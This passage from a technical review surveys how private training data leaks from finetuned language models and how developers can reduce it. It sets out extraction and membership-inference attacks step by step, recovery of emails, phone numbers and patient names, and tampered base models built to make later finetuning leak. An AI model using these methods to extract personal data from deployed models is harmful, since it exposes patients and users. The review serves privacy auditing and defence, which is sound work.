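The outputs can be valuable even if few of them are true copies. Barbero and colleagues used the chat opening to generate about 930,000 examples, filtered them with Gemini 2.5, and finetuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B on the filtered set. They compared this model with the same base finetuned on the original data.

The two models scored within one point of each other on three of the eight benchmarks. The model trained on extracted data was 2 to 5 points better on three others, including school maths, and 4 points worse on competition maths. It was also worse at following precise instructions, scoring 50% compared with the other model's 66%. The researchers suspect that too few of the outputs exercised this skill.

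They repeated the test with reinforcement learning, training a Qwen2.5 model on 57,000 maths problems. They then generated 100,000 outputs from it and kept 57,000 after filtering. A new model trained on those outputs did about as well on four maths benchmarks as the one trained on the original problems.

These results show that a released model can substitute for much of its training data. They are weaker evidence that the model memorized that data, because a new model could also learn from good imitations, and the filtering may have left examples that were better than the originals.

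### Recovering the missing half of a pair

Some attackers already have part of the finetuning data. For example, a company might publish its customers' questions but keep its experts' answers secret. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* considers two goals for an attacker in this position. One is reconstruction, which means recovering text as close as possible to the original answers, and the other is retraining, which means getting pairs that will train a good model, even if the wording differs from the original. The paper also studies recovering instructions from known answers.

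The obvious method is to give the finetuned model the instruction and take its answer. In 10,000 attempts with a Llama-2 model, no answer exactly matched the training data. Yet when the model was given the correct text up to each point, its top-ranked next token was right 83% of the time. Some of that accuracy is general skill at predicting English. Even at 83%, the chance of getting 100 tokens in a row right would be about one in 120 million if the errors were independent.

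Their method tries to correct the wrong turns:

1. The finetuned model answers the instruction, always choosing its most likely token. The attacker marks up to ten places where that token's probability was below 0.8.
2. At each place, the attacker forces the second most likely token and lets the finetuned model finish the answer. The base model also writes answers from these beginnings.
3. From the finetuned model's answers, the attacker keeps two. One is the closest on average to the base model's answers, and the other is the least like the finetuned model's own alternatives.
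4. For retraining, if part of the instruction is missing, the finetuned model fills it in to suit the answer.

The researchers expect the first answer to capture examples the model learned only lightly and the second to capture those it learned well. The table shows results for models finetuned on 3,000 pairs, when the attacker knew all of one half of each pair. The scores are BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary generation had the same number of attempts.

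| Known half → missing half | Ordinary generation | Differentiated |
|---|---|---|
| Coding instruction → answer | 0.651 | 0.676 |
| Maths question → answer | 0.390 | 0.445 |
| Code → instruction | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| Maths answer → question | 0.181 | 0.227 |

The method's gains are small compared with the effect of what the attacker already knows. The score for the answers fell from 0.445 to 0.255 when the attacker had only a quarter of the sentences in each maths question. The method's gain was larger on a model trained on a million real chatbot conversations, where it scored 0.313, compared with 0.210 for ordinary generation.

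Access to the true base model added almost nothing. In a test on 100 maths questions, the method scored 0.465 with the true base, 0.463 with Gemma and 0.455 with ChatGLM3, both unrelated models. The comparison seems to need only a model that gives generic answers. The second of the two kept answers doesn't depend on the base at all, and it was the better match 69% of the time in the harder attack, which recovers instructions from answers.

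The objection about imitation applies here too. A model finetuned on Python exercises would write a similar class for an exercise it had never seen, and the main results don't compare these scores with scores on unseen pairs. Retraining results can't rule out imitation either. In some tests on code, attackers who saw only part of each instruction ended up with a better model than those who saw all of it, so a better model doesn't imply more accurate recovery.

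The researchers also propose a defence for companies that sell access to a model, though it does not protect models whose weights are published. Before returning probabilities, the company raises the top token's logit so that its probability is always above the attacker's threshold. This hides the places where the probability was originally lower. On a coding benchmark, performance changed by less than three percentage points in most settings.

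### Names, email addresses and phone numbers

Experiments with planted personal details give the clearest evidence of memory. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, finetuned small models for three passes on data that contained email addresses and phone numbers a set number of times. The attacker knew the text just before each missing detail. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used the same 50 details at every frequency:

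| Copies in the training data | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details recovered | 0% | 36% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

The zero shows that the model couldn't guess these details from the context, so the recoveries at higher frequencies must come from memory. The chat-opening experiments lacked this kind of control.

Other models needed more repetition. In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-1B revealed 64% of the details at ten copies, while Gemma-3-1B revealed almost none at ten and 62% at fifty. The set-up for all these figures favoured the attacker, because the researchers had trained the models to fill in the missing detail in response to the same prompt.

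Noor and colleagues also checked whether membership scores predicted which planted details the models would reveal. The window vote from Chen and colleagues' attack had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance, while plain loss had an AUC of 0.69.

#### When the attacker knows only a name

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) gave the attacker less to start from in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit, assigned them to invented people, and added tasks such as drafting an email to the person's doctor. One person's details could recur in several conversations. They then fully finetuned Qwen2.5-7B for five passes over the data. For the medical data, the table shows how often the attacker's 50 best guesses included the right detail.

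| Attacker knows | Detail | Base model | Finetuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Name | City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Name | Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% |
| Name and redacted record | Email address | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| Name and redacted record | City | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Name and redacted record | Date of birth | 0% | 2.6% |

Since the people are invented, the base model's correct answers are guesses. Email addresses often contain the person's name, and a large city is a likely answer. In the legal data, an attacker with a summary of the person's case found the right city 36% of the time with the finetuned model, but also 32% of the time with the base model.

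Knowing the format of the data helped about as much as knowing the patient's record. When the attacker combined the patient's name with generic medical text in the right format, the finetuned model gave the correct email address 21.1% of the time and the correct city 22.3% of the time. An outsider could learn the format from contrastive decoding and then use it to ask about a particular patient.

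Furukawa and Oprea assume that the attacker doesn't have the base model, so they use the finetuned model as its own reference. For a candidate detail $c$, the score is

$$\log p_{\text{ft}}(c \mid \text{prompt about the person}) - \log p_{\text{ft}}(c \mid \text{generic prompt}),$$

where the generic prompt might be "The date of birth is". This lowers the rank of dates and cities that the model would name for anyone. The researchers leave the correction out for email addresses, because a generic prompt doesn't contain the name from which the model guesses the address. An outsider with the base could give it the prompt about the person and subtract that score instead, which should remove such guesses too.

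#### Names in real hospital records

The results are less clear for real patients. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used 26,306 discharge summaries from a German orthopaedics department. They trained models to write the follow-up plan from the rest of the summary, so patients' names appeared in the input but not in the text the models learned to write. The attacker supplied the 50 tokens before a name. The table shows first how many recovered names were correct for the given passage, then how many matched any name in the data.

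| Model | Correct name, base | Correct name, finetuned | Any name, base | Any name, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 1 | 1,940 | 1,604 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 6 | 945 | 4,803 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 8 | 1,781 | 5,469 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 | 40 | 1,183 | 1,437 |

The finetuned 1B model produced 1,604 matches with names in the hospital's records, but its base model, which had never seen the records, produced even more, presumably because many of the names are common. Someone who tested only the finetuned model might therefore report a serious leak. Finetuning greatly increased the matches for two of the models. But the finetuned 8B model's 5,469 matches were mostly repeats, covering only 310 different names, compared with 1,002 for its base.

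Adding the first letter of the name to the prompt revealed a difference between the smallest model before and after finetuning. With the letter added, it gave the correct name 25 times before finetuning and 91 times after, though both totals covered only 15 different names.

In these records, repetition did not predict leakage well. The number of times a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the 1B model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. The most likely reason these results differ from Noor and colleagues' is that Noor and colleagues' models had to write the repeated details, while Szep and colleagues' models only had to read them. The model in Ronaghi and colleagues' study was trained on the clinical notes themselves, and nearly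 every note it generated contained copied text.

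## How training choices change the amount that leaks

Several ordinary training choices affect how much a model leaks. The developer decides whether the model learns to write a patient's details or only reads them, how many weights to train, how many passes to make, how much text to use and which public model to start from. Training all the weights instead of an adapter makes the largest measured difference to membership tests. Mixing in unrelated text mainly hides the topic of the finetuning data. Few studies check whether the model that leaked less had also learned less.

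### Full finetuning compared with LoRA

Ilić and colleagues finetuned three models on XSum, a set of news articles, once by updating all the weights and once with a rank-16 adapter. They ran EZ-MIA, their test that compares a finetuned model with its public base at the tokens the finetuned model gets wrong. The table shows the share of members the test found.

| Model | Full, 1% FPR | LoRA, 1% FPR | Full, 0.1% FPR | LoRA, 0.1% FPR |
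|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, membership inference on the small GPT-2 adapter identified barely more training records than guessing would. On the fully finetuned Llama-2, it identified nearly every training record, even at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But leakage with LoRA rises with model size, and the 55-fold reduction comes from the smallest model, which is the least like what a hospital would finetune today.

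The size of the reduction also depends on the data. With the same adapter settings, EZ-MIA found about five times as many members in Llama-2 finetuned on AG News as in Llama-2 finetuned on WikiText. On AG News, it even found more members than in a fully finetuned GPT-2.

Ilić and colleagues report no loss or task score for either version of each model, so they don't show that the two versions performed equally well. For the two larger models, they used the same learning rate and three passes with both methods. This may not be a fair comparison, because an adapter learns more slowly at the same learning rate, and developers commonly give LoRA a higher one. An adapter that had learned nothing would get the best possible score in the table, 1%, so some of LoRA's apparent protection may come from weaker learning.

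In *SOFT*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) allowed for this by giving LoRA five passes and full finetuning three in their tests on Pythia-6.9B. They write that they trained both to the same level of performance, but elsewhere they say that LoRA "results in significant utility loss", so the paper doesn't settle the question either.

They also finetuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 texts from each of six sources and ran ten attacks. Full finetuning gave an average AUC of 0.819 and an average TPR of 36.0% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 0.641 and 18.1% for LoRA. These averages understate how much leaks because one of the ten "attacks" only counts words and doesn't use the model.

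One of the stronger attacks divides the finetuned model's loss by another model's loss. On general web pages, at an FPR of 1%, it found 89.6% of members after full finetuning and still found 31.7% after LoRA. The AUC fell only from 0.949 to 0.918, which understates how much LoRA reduced confident identification. The attack used a public model other than the true base for comparison, so an outsider with the true base might find more members.

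Zhang and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B with adapter ranks from 1 to 128 and found that higher ranks leaked more. In a separate test of their defence, which paraphrases some of the training texts, a rank of 8 lowered both the AUC and the quality of the model's predictions. Reducing the rank to protect the data may therefore make the model worse.

### Why LoRA looks safe in some studies

Wang and Li report much more reassuring results in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025). They finetuned four sizes of GPT-2 for ten passes over scientific papers from 2023, which GPT-2 can't have seen in pretraining. They then had each model generate 1,000 texts from only a start token and checked them with software that detects plagiarism, including paraphrases.

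One series of experiments repeated each paper up to 20 times and used fewer distinct papers to keep the total amount of text the same. With 20 copies of each paper, the fully finetuned small GPT-2 paraphrased its training data in over half of the texts it generated. The LoRA version's rate stayed near zero, even though it saw each paper 200 times over ten passes.

Full finetuning also got the highest scores for overlap with reference texts, though LoRA came close. A second test, on conversations between patients and doctors, provides little evidence on whether the two methods perform equally well, because neither made GPT-2 noticeably better at the task. On one measure of overlap, the model scored 0.081 before any finetuning, 0.084 after full finetuning on 10,000 conversations and 0.082 after LoRA.

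Ran and colleagues warn that LoRA still leaks training data, and their membership tests clearly beat guessing even at a rank of only 4. Both findings can be true, because detecting that a record was in the training data requires the model to have memorised much less of it than reproducing it unprompted does.

Wang and Li's attack was also weak. They didn't prompt the model with opening words from the corpus or compare it with its base, and they didn't test stronger extraction methods. LoRA doesn't make recitation impossible, since Swadha and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters to recite whole documents.

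The two studies also placed their adapters differently. Wang and Li describe LoRA as an addition to the attention layers, while Ran and colleagues added adapters to every linear layer, including the ones that leak most.

For the hospital, LoRA makes the model much less likely to produce a patient's letter without prompting. It also makes the neighbour's letter harder to confirm, though how much harder varies widely with the data. It does little to hide the topic, because the trace it left in the activation differences was only slightly weaker than the one left by full finetuning.

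### Which layers the adapter covers

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. In Llama-2, the feed-forward part widens each position's vector with two matrices, called up and gate, and narrows it with a third, called down. A developer using LoRA can choose which of these matrices get an adapter.

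Ran and colleagues left the adapters off the up and gate matrices and raised the rank of the remaining adapters to keep the number of trained parameters about the same. Any drop in leakage should therefore come from the adapters' position rather than their size. The table gives the highest AUC among attacks that used the base model, and includes a high dropout rate for comparison.

| Llama-2 finetune | News | Chatbot conversations | Medical questions |
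|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on all matrices | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Without up | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.734 |
| Without gate | 0.685 | 0.672 | 0.710 |
| Without up and gate | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 |
| All matrices, 95% dropout | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.691 |

Leaving out both matrices reduced performance only slightly on the news and the conversations, but it made the model moderately worse at medical questions. The researchers suggest that medical knowledge may depend on the excluded matrices. If so, leaving them out is least attractive for the kind of data a hospital has.

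Adapters on the attention matrices alone gave an AUC of about 0.60 on the news. This may partly explain Wang and Li's low figures.

Ran and colleagues also tried two methods that train even fewer parameters. One learns a short artificial prompt, and the other learns only a set of scaling factors. The best AUC on the news data was about 0.55 for both. The researchers don't report how well these models performed, so the low AUCs may again reflect weaker learning.

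### Dropout and weight decay

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, making it harder for the network to rely on the details of single examples. Ran and colleagues found that dropout worked against membership tests only at rates far higher than usual. Their default was 5%, and raising it to 25% changed the best AUC by less than 0.01. A rate of 95% reduced the AUC on the news from 0.764 to 0.610.

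Surprisingly, the loss on unseen news and conversations was almost the same with 95% dropout as with none, and the loss on medical questions rose only from 0.952 to 0.959. At 99%, the models were clearly worse. These results are the best evidence here that a developer can reduce leakage without making the model learn less, because the comparison includes both leakage and loss. However, they come from a single base model. Ran and colleagues also measured leakage only by AUC, so dropout might still leave a few records fully exposed.

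Wang and Li also found that moderate dropout made generated texts less similar to the training data, usually with little loss of performance. In their tests on a small Llama model, doubling the constant that multiplies the adapter made the texts more similar to the training data and lowered performance. A few outputs came very close to training examples.

Weight decay, which pulls the trained weights towards zero, made no difference in Ran and colleagues' tests, but their settings were too weak to support their conclusion that it can't reduce the risk for LoRA. Their training algorithm shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay rate. At their highest setting, that fraction is 0.0001 × 0.1, or one part in 100,000. Three passes over 10,000 records in batches of 16 take 1,875 steps, so the decay removed less than 2% of any weight.

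### The number of passes

More passes over the corpus always made records easier to detect. Ran and colleagues found that models trained for ten passes were almost fully exposed, but these models had also trained past the point where their loss on unseen text was lowest. A developer who stops at that point avoids the extra leakage from later passes without increasing loss on unseen text.

Stopping after one pass is not enough to protect the records. When Ilić and colleagues fully finetuned GPT-2 XL on news articles, the EZ-MIA attack identified 54.1% of the training set's members after one pass and 90.2% after three, at a false positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues also found substantial leakage after one pass of full finetuning.

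Developers often check for overfitting by comparing the loss on training texts with the loss on unseen ones. Within a single training run, the gap between the two grew along with the success of the attacks, but it is a poor guide to how leakage differs across datasets. After three passes over the training data in Ran and colleagues' tests, the gap was 0.059 for the news and only 0.007 for the chatbot conversations, yet the AUCs were similar, at 0.765 and 0.721. With 95% dropout, the model predicted unseen conversations slightly better than its training conversations, but the best attack still had an AUC of 0.611.

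The gap is a difference between two averages, so it can miss a leak when the training texts are harder to predict than the unseen ones. An attacker can use the base model to correct for the difficulty of each record. A hospital that sees no gap therefore can't conclude that its records are safe, and should run the membership tests itself.

### Corpus size and repeated records

Each record has less influence on a model trained on a larger corpus, which is why EZ-MIA became less accurate as Ilić and colleagues trained on more texts. The AUC of the simpler test, which subtracts the two models' losses, also fell, from 0.684 with 10,000 texts to 0.595 with 250,000, but both tests still did better than guessing with the larger corpus.

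This may also explain some of the high scores in Zhang and colleagues' study, which used only 1,000 texts at a time. Other things being equal, a small clinic that finetunes on its own records faces a higher risk of leakage than a large hospital group.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, models trained on fewer documents showed a weaker trace of their topic, though they also learned the planted facts less well. Adding more notes of the same kind would therefore make the notes' topic easier to detect, even as it made each patient's letter harder to detect.

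Repetition undoes some of the benefit of size. In Wang and Li's experiments, the fully finetuned models copied steadily more as each text occurred more often. When each text occurred at least five times, some outputs were nearly identical to training texts. The effect of repetition is hard to isolate because the number of distinct texts fell as repetition increased. With 20 copies of each paper, the model trained on a twentieth as many papers.

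### Mixing in unrelated text

If a narrow corpus leaves a trace because all its texts are about the same thing, adding texts about other things should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues tested this on three small models they trained on false facts. They kept the 40,000 documents about the facts and added ordinary web text, from a tenth as much to twice as much.

Mixing even one part web text into ten parts finetuning data sharply weakened the trace. In the Llama model, the trace fell to the level of the comparison without finetuning. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above grade 2, which requires identifying only the rough topic. In the Qwen model, some topic-related tokens remained even with twice as much web text as finetuning data.

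With mixing, the Llama model learned the false facts less well. Its trace also faded fastest, so the weaker trace may partly reflect weaker learning. Learning declined much less in the other two models. Suppressing chosen concepts inside the model during training did little to remove the trace.

The protection also depends on the method the outsider uses. *Diff Mining*, which counts the tokens whose logits rose most on ordinary text, did better than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio, from no web text to twice as much web text as finetuning data. An agent that received its tokens also described the training more accurately. This is probably because the lens needs a strong average shift, while Diff Mining can detect small, consistent increases. A developer who tests a mixed finetune only with the lens could wrongly conclude that the topic is hidden.

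Other methods can also work when the finetuning data is heavily diluted. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle, the model that answers questions about activations, sometimes named the secret word in Taboo models whose training data was 90% general chat.

None of these tests shows that mixing protects individual records, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. Training on web text penalises the model for predicting medical words where they don't belong, which reduces the constant shift towards medicine. But it doesn't penalise the model for predicting a patient's diagnosis after the patient's name, because that name never occurs in the web text. The model can therefore stop favouring medical words in an article on football and still have the letter memorised.

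The older experiment by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues supports this. Their search recovered the phrase about Turkey from the newsgroup messages even though the retraining data contained 800 times as much public text as newsgroup text. Adding the public text reduced leakage compared with training on the messages alone, but one of their main findings is that adding non-sensitive data does not reliably protect private data.

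Mixing therefore hides the topic best from someone who doesn't know what to look for and relies on average activations. It protects less against someone who counts logit changes, and probably little against someone who already suspects the topic or has a particular letter. Mixing in general web text mostly hides that the notes are medical, which the hospital's model card may state anyway. To hide that they came from an HIV clinic, the hospital would probably need to mix in medical text from other specialties, which none of these studies tried.

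### The choice of base model

Some base models leak more than others under the same training settings. In Ran and colleagues' tests on medical questions, the best AUC was 0.592 for GPT-2 XL, 0.686 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.775 for Llama-2. A more capable model may learn more from each record in the same three passes.

The evidence on model size alone is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger Pythia models leaked more after full finetuning. With LoRA, Ilić and colleagues also found more leakage in larger models, while Ran and colleagues found that leakage rose with size up to about a billion parameters and then fell. Ran and colleagues lowered the rank for larger models to keep the number of trained parameters about the same, whereas Ilić and colleagues kept the rank fixed, which gives a larger model a larger adapter with more capacity to memorize individual records.

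All of these results assume that nobody has tampered with the base model. An attacker can also publish a base model whose weights they have altered so that later finetuning leaks more. Ran and colleagues describe one such attack, *PreCurious*, which makes membership tests on the finetuned model more successful. *MineGrad* also relies on tampering with the base model, and it recovers finetuning data.

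Ran and colleagues consider this a demanding attack because the victim has to use the attacker's model. A hospital that gets a well-known base directly from its developer is in little danger. The risk is greater with a copy that a stranger has converted, compressed or "improved" and uploaded again. It may perform normally on every test the hospital runs, because the change only matters once finetuning begins. The hospital can detect an altered copy by checking that its files match the ones the developer published.

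## Protections before release and what they cost

Before publishing its model, the hospital can change how it trains, rewrite the notes it trains on, or limit what outsiders see. Only differentially private training has a mathematical limit on leakage that still holds when an outsider has the weights and the base model. It makes the model less accurate, and it protects individual records but not what they have in common. The other protections usually have smaller drawbacks, but most have no guarantee, and some stop working once the weights are public.

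### How differentially private finetuning works

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two corpora that differ in a single record, and let $A$ be a training method that involves some randomness. The method is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

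When $\varepsilon$, the privacy budget, is small, training on either corpus produces nearly the same range of models. $\delta$ is the small chance of failure allowed, such as one in 100,000.

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes each training step:

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ separately for every record in a random batch.
2. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to length $C$ if it is longer than that.
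3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise in proportion to $C$.
4. Divide by the batch size $B$ and update the weights.

As a formula, with learning rate $\eta$ and noise level $\sigma$, the step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

Each training step can reveal a little more about the private data, so an accounting method adds up the privacy loss over the whole run. Developers usually choose a limit on this total, $\varepsilon$, and then work out how much noise they need for the planned number of steps.

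Suppose the clipping threshold $C$ is 1. The model predicts a letter about a rare disease poorly, so the letter's gradient has length 20, and clipping shrinks it to 1. No letter can now change the sum of the gradients by more than 1, which is small enough for the noise to hide. But if the gradients of a thousand letters in the batch all point in the same direction, their sum is far larger than the noise, and the model learns what those letters have in common.

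### What the guarantee rules out

For membership inference, the definition gives a limit on the true-positive rate:

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR} + \delta.$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$ and an FPR of 1%, no attack can find more than about 2.7% of the members, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by at most about 2.7. If the stranger thinks there is a 50% chance that the neighbour's letter was in the corpus, a flag raises that to at most 73%.

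At $\varepsilon = 8$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, so the limit on the TPR at an FPR of 1% is far above 100% and has no effect. At that FPR, the bound only helps if $\varepsilon$ is below about 4.6. It is more useful against an attacker who tolerates very few false alarms. At an FPR of 0.01%, $\varepsilon = 8$ limits the TPR to about 30%.

A privacy bound that is too loose to guarantee anything doesn't mean that the records leak. The bound accounts for the worst possible record and an attacker who knows every other record in the corpus, and real attacks are usually much less successful than it allows.

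The guarantee covers the weights and anything an outsider can compute from them. Comparing the model with its base doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the base does not depend on the hospital's notes. But if a letter was also in the base model's pretraining data, private finetuning can't undo that exposure.

### One note, one patient or the whole corpus

The protection depends on what the hospital counts as one record. Ronaghi and colleagues' clinical corpus had about 14 notes per patient. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues explain that a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for one record becomes $k\varepsilon$ for a group of $k$. Training that protects each note at $\varepsilon = 1$ therefore protects an average patient only at $\varepsilon = 14$, which is almost no guarantee. The hospital can fix this by clipping the combined gradient of all of a patient's notes, but each batch then has fewer separate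 contributions to outweigh the noise.

The guarantee doesn't hide what the records have in common, however the hospital defines a record. Removing any one letter from a cancer ward's corpus would hardly change the model's shift towards oncology, so private training allows that shift. An outsider may still be able to infer the topic from the activation differences. A guarantee for each patient also doesn't protect a consultant who signs a quarter of the letters.

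The hospital could instead treat the whole corpus as one record, but the finetuned model would then have to be nearly indistinguishable from the public base, which never saw the notes. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such a model "cannot be significantly more useful" than the base.

### How much accuracy private training costs

The researchers who tested dropout and adapter placement on Llama-2 also trained it with a differentially private version of LoRA. The table shows the loss on unseen text and the AUC of the best attack that used the base model.

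| Privacy budget | News, loss | News, AUC | Medical questions, loss | Medical questions, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1.098 | 0.765 | 0.950 | 0.775 |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 1.223 | 0.539 | 1.090 | 0.520 |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 1.256 | 0.527 | 1.134 | 0.506 |
| $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 1.969 | 0.531 | 1.473 | 0.516 |

Even at $\varepsilon = 10$, where the formal bound rules out almost nothing, the attacks did little better than guessing. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ made the model worse without clearly improving protection, at least as measured by AUC. On the medical questions, the rise in loss at $\varepsilon = 10$ means the model gave the correct token about 13% less probability on average. Training also took 7 to 31 times as long, and the researchers concluded that the method was impractical.

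Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, where private finetuning improved their models on the new task without noticeably worsening their performance on other text.

The two accounts are compatible because one compares the private model with an ordinary finetune and the other compares it with the base. Results from Zhang and colleagues show both effects. Before finetuning, a small Llama model had a perplexity of 13.19 on scientific papers. Private LoRA lowered it to 12.65 at $\varepsilon = 10$, about a third of the improvement from SOFT, their own defence, which lowered it to 11.58. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, private LoRA learned nothing. Private training at $\varepsilon = 1$ required 67% more computation, a far smaller increase than in the Llama-2 tests, so the slowdown probably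 depends a lot on the software and settings.

Zhang and colleagues' finetuning sets had only 1,000 texts, which puts private training at a disadvantage. The noise that private training adds at each step doesn't grow with the batch, so it is relatively smaller in a larger batch. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that private finetuning generally needs large datasets and large batches. A hospital with hundreds of thousands of notes should therefore lose less accuracy than a clinic with a thousand. The paper also cites scaling research which found that, with $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best model size was about 100 million parameters with privacy and 10 billion without.

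Training fewer parameters usually reduces the performance lost to private training. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which applies private training to medical chatbots, explains that the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but the noise affects every parameter the developer trains. In *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026), an adapter smaller than LoRA's predicted text better at every privacy budget tested. Full finetuning predicted best without privacy, but private training shrank its lead considerably. Adapters still lose some performance, and *DP-SelFT* (2026) cites drops of several points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

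Classifiers may need less detail from their training texts than models that generate text. Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash (2024), in *SoK*, tested defences on classifiers of tweets and film reviews. Differentially private training at $\varepsilon = 2$ gave most of the models the best protection, but LoRA alone also reduced the privacy risk considerably and hardly affected accuracy.

### What still leaks under private training

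Marek and colleagues measured leakage on Pythia 1B, using four finetuning methods and two kinds of attack. One attack subtracts the loss of a reference model, apparently the public base. The stronger one uses a model the attacker trains on similar private data. The table gives average AUCs.

| Attacker's reference | Finetuning text | No privacy | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
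| Pythia 1B | Unlike the pretraining data | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Pythia 1B | Like the pretraining data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Model trained on similar data | Unlike the pretraining data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Model trained on similar data | Like the pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

An outsider with only the public base would learn little at $\varepsilon = 8$. Another hospital with similar notes could apparently do much better.

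However, some of the stronger attack's results are too high to come only from leakage in private training. Differential privacy limits the AUC to about $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 0.525 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but the table has averages of 0.61 and 0.64, and one fully finetuned model reached 0.80. Something else must have contributed, such as a difference between the members and non-members or an error in the privacy accounting. The same problem may have raised the figures at $\varepsilon = 8$.

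Marek and colleagues also conclude that finetuning text leaks more when it resembles the pretraining data. That would mean less leakage from hospital notes, which are seldom public. But most of the difference under the stronger attack comes from prefix tuning, which trains a short artificial prompt. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the attack's average AUC against prefix tuning was 0.90 on familiar kinds of text and 0.63 on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers trained only the last layer, unfamiliar text leaked more, with an average AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.70 for familiar text.

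### Combining two models to prevent recitation

Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, offer a different guarantee. Their method, SCP-Δr, splits the corpus in half and finetunes a separate copy of the base on each half. If all of a patient's letters are in one half, only one of the two models can have memorised them. To choose each token, the system combines both models with the base:

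1. It divides each model's token probabilities by their geometric mean over the vocabulary, which gives relative probabilities.
2. For each finetuned model, it keeps the relative probabilities of the ten tokens that contribute most to the model's difference from the base. It replaces the rest with the base's values.
3. For every token, it takes the smaller of the two models' values, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

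Suppose the next token is a digit in a patient's phone number. The model that memorised the number gives the right digit a probability of 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each, while the other model gives every digit 0.1. If the system took the smaller ordinary probability for each digit and rescaled the results to sum to 1, the right digit would still get 0.53. With relative probabilities, it gets 0.15, close to the 0.1 of a random guess, even without the second step.

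The guarantee limits the factor by which the combined system can raise a token's probability above what either of the two adjusted models gives it. On a set of mathematics abstracts, this limit was about 1.004 or less for 99% of prompts. Segal and colleagues then derive a limit on what an attacker can learn by comparing the system with a similar one that never saw the target record. For rare tokens, the two systems' probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.053, times a correction that the researchers expect to be small but don't bound in advance. This limit applies to each token separately, and a factor of 1.053 per token multiplies to about 175 over 100 tokens, so the guarantee is much weaker for long passages than for single words.

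The researchers tested the system on 7-billion-parameter models that they had trained for 50 passes to encourage memorisation. In one test, the attacker knew a person's name and tried to extract a ten-digit ID. In the others, the attacker had the true text up to each point and took the system's most likely next token.

| Attack | No protection | SCP-Δr | Same attack on unseen text |
|---|---|---|---|
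| Complete ID from a name | 73% | Under 0.1% | About 0% |
| Next token, mathematics abstracts | 84% | 46% | 38% |
| Next token, stories | 92% | 60% | 45% |
| Next token, code | 84% | 60% | 51% |

The protection worked very well for the IDs, but less well for ordinary text. The system still predicted text from its training data better than text it hadn't seen, so some information leaked.

The system was slightly more accurate on unseen text than the unprotected model. But the unprotected model had trained on only half the corpus, for far more passes than usual, so the test doesn't show that the system matches a model trained sensibly on all the data.

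The guarantee also assumes that no sensitive text appears in both halves. Doctors copy text between notes, so the hospital would have to put all of a patient's notes in the same half and look for passages that recur across patients.

Publishing the weights removes this protection. The system is a rule for combining three models, and an outsider who had the models could ignore the rule and run each finetuned model alone. Amit and colleagues make the same point about methods that apply differential privacy only to a model's outputs. The three-model system suits a hospital that keeps its models on its own servers.

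### Rewriting the most exposed records

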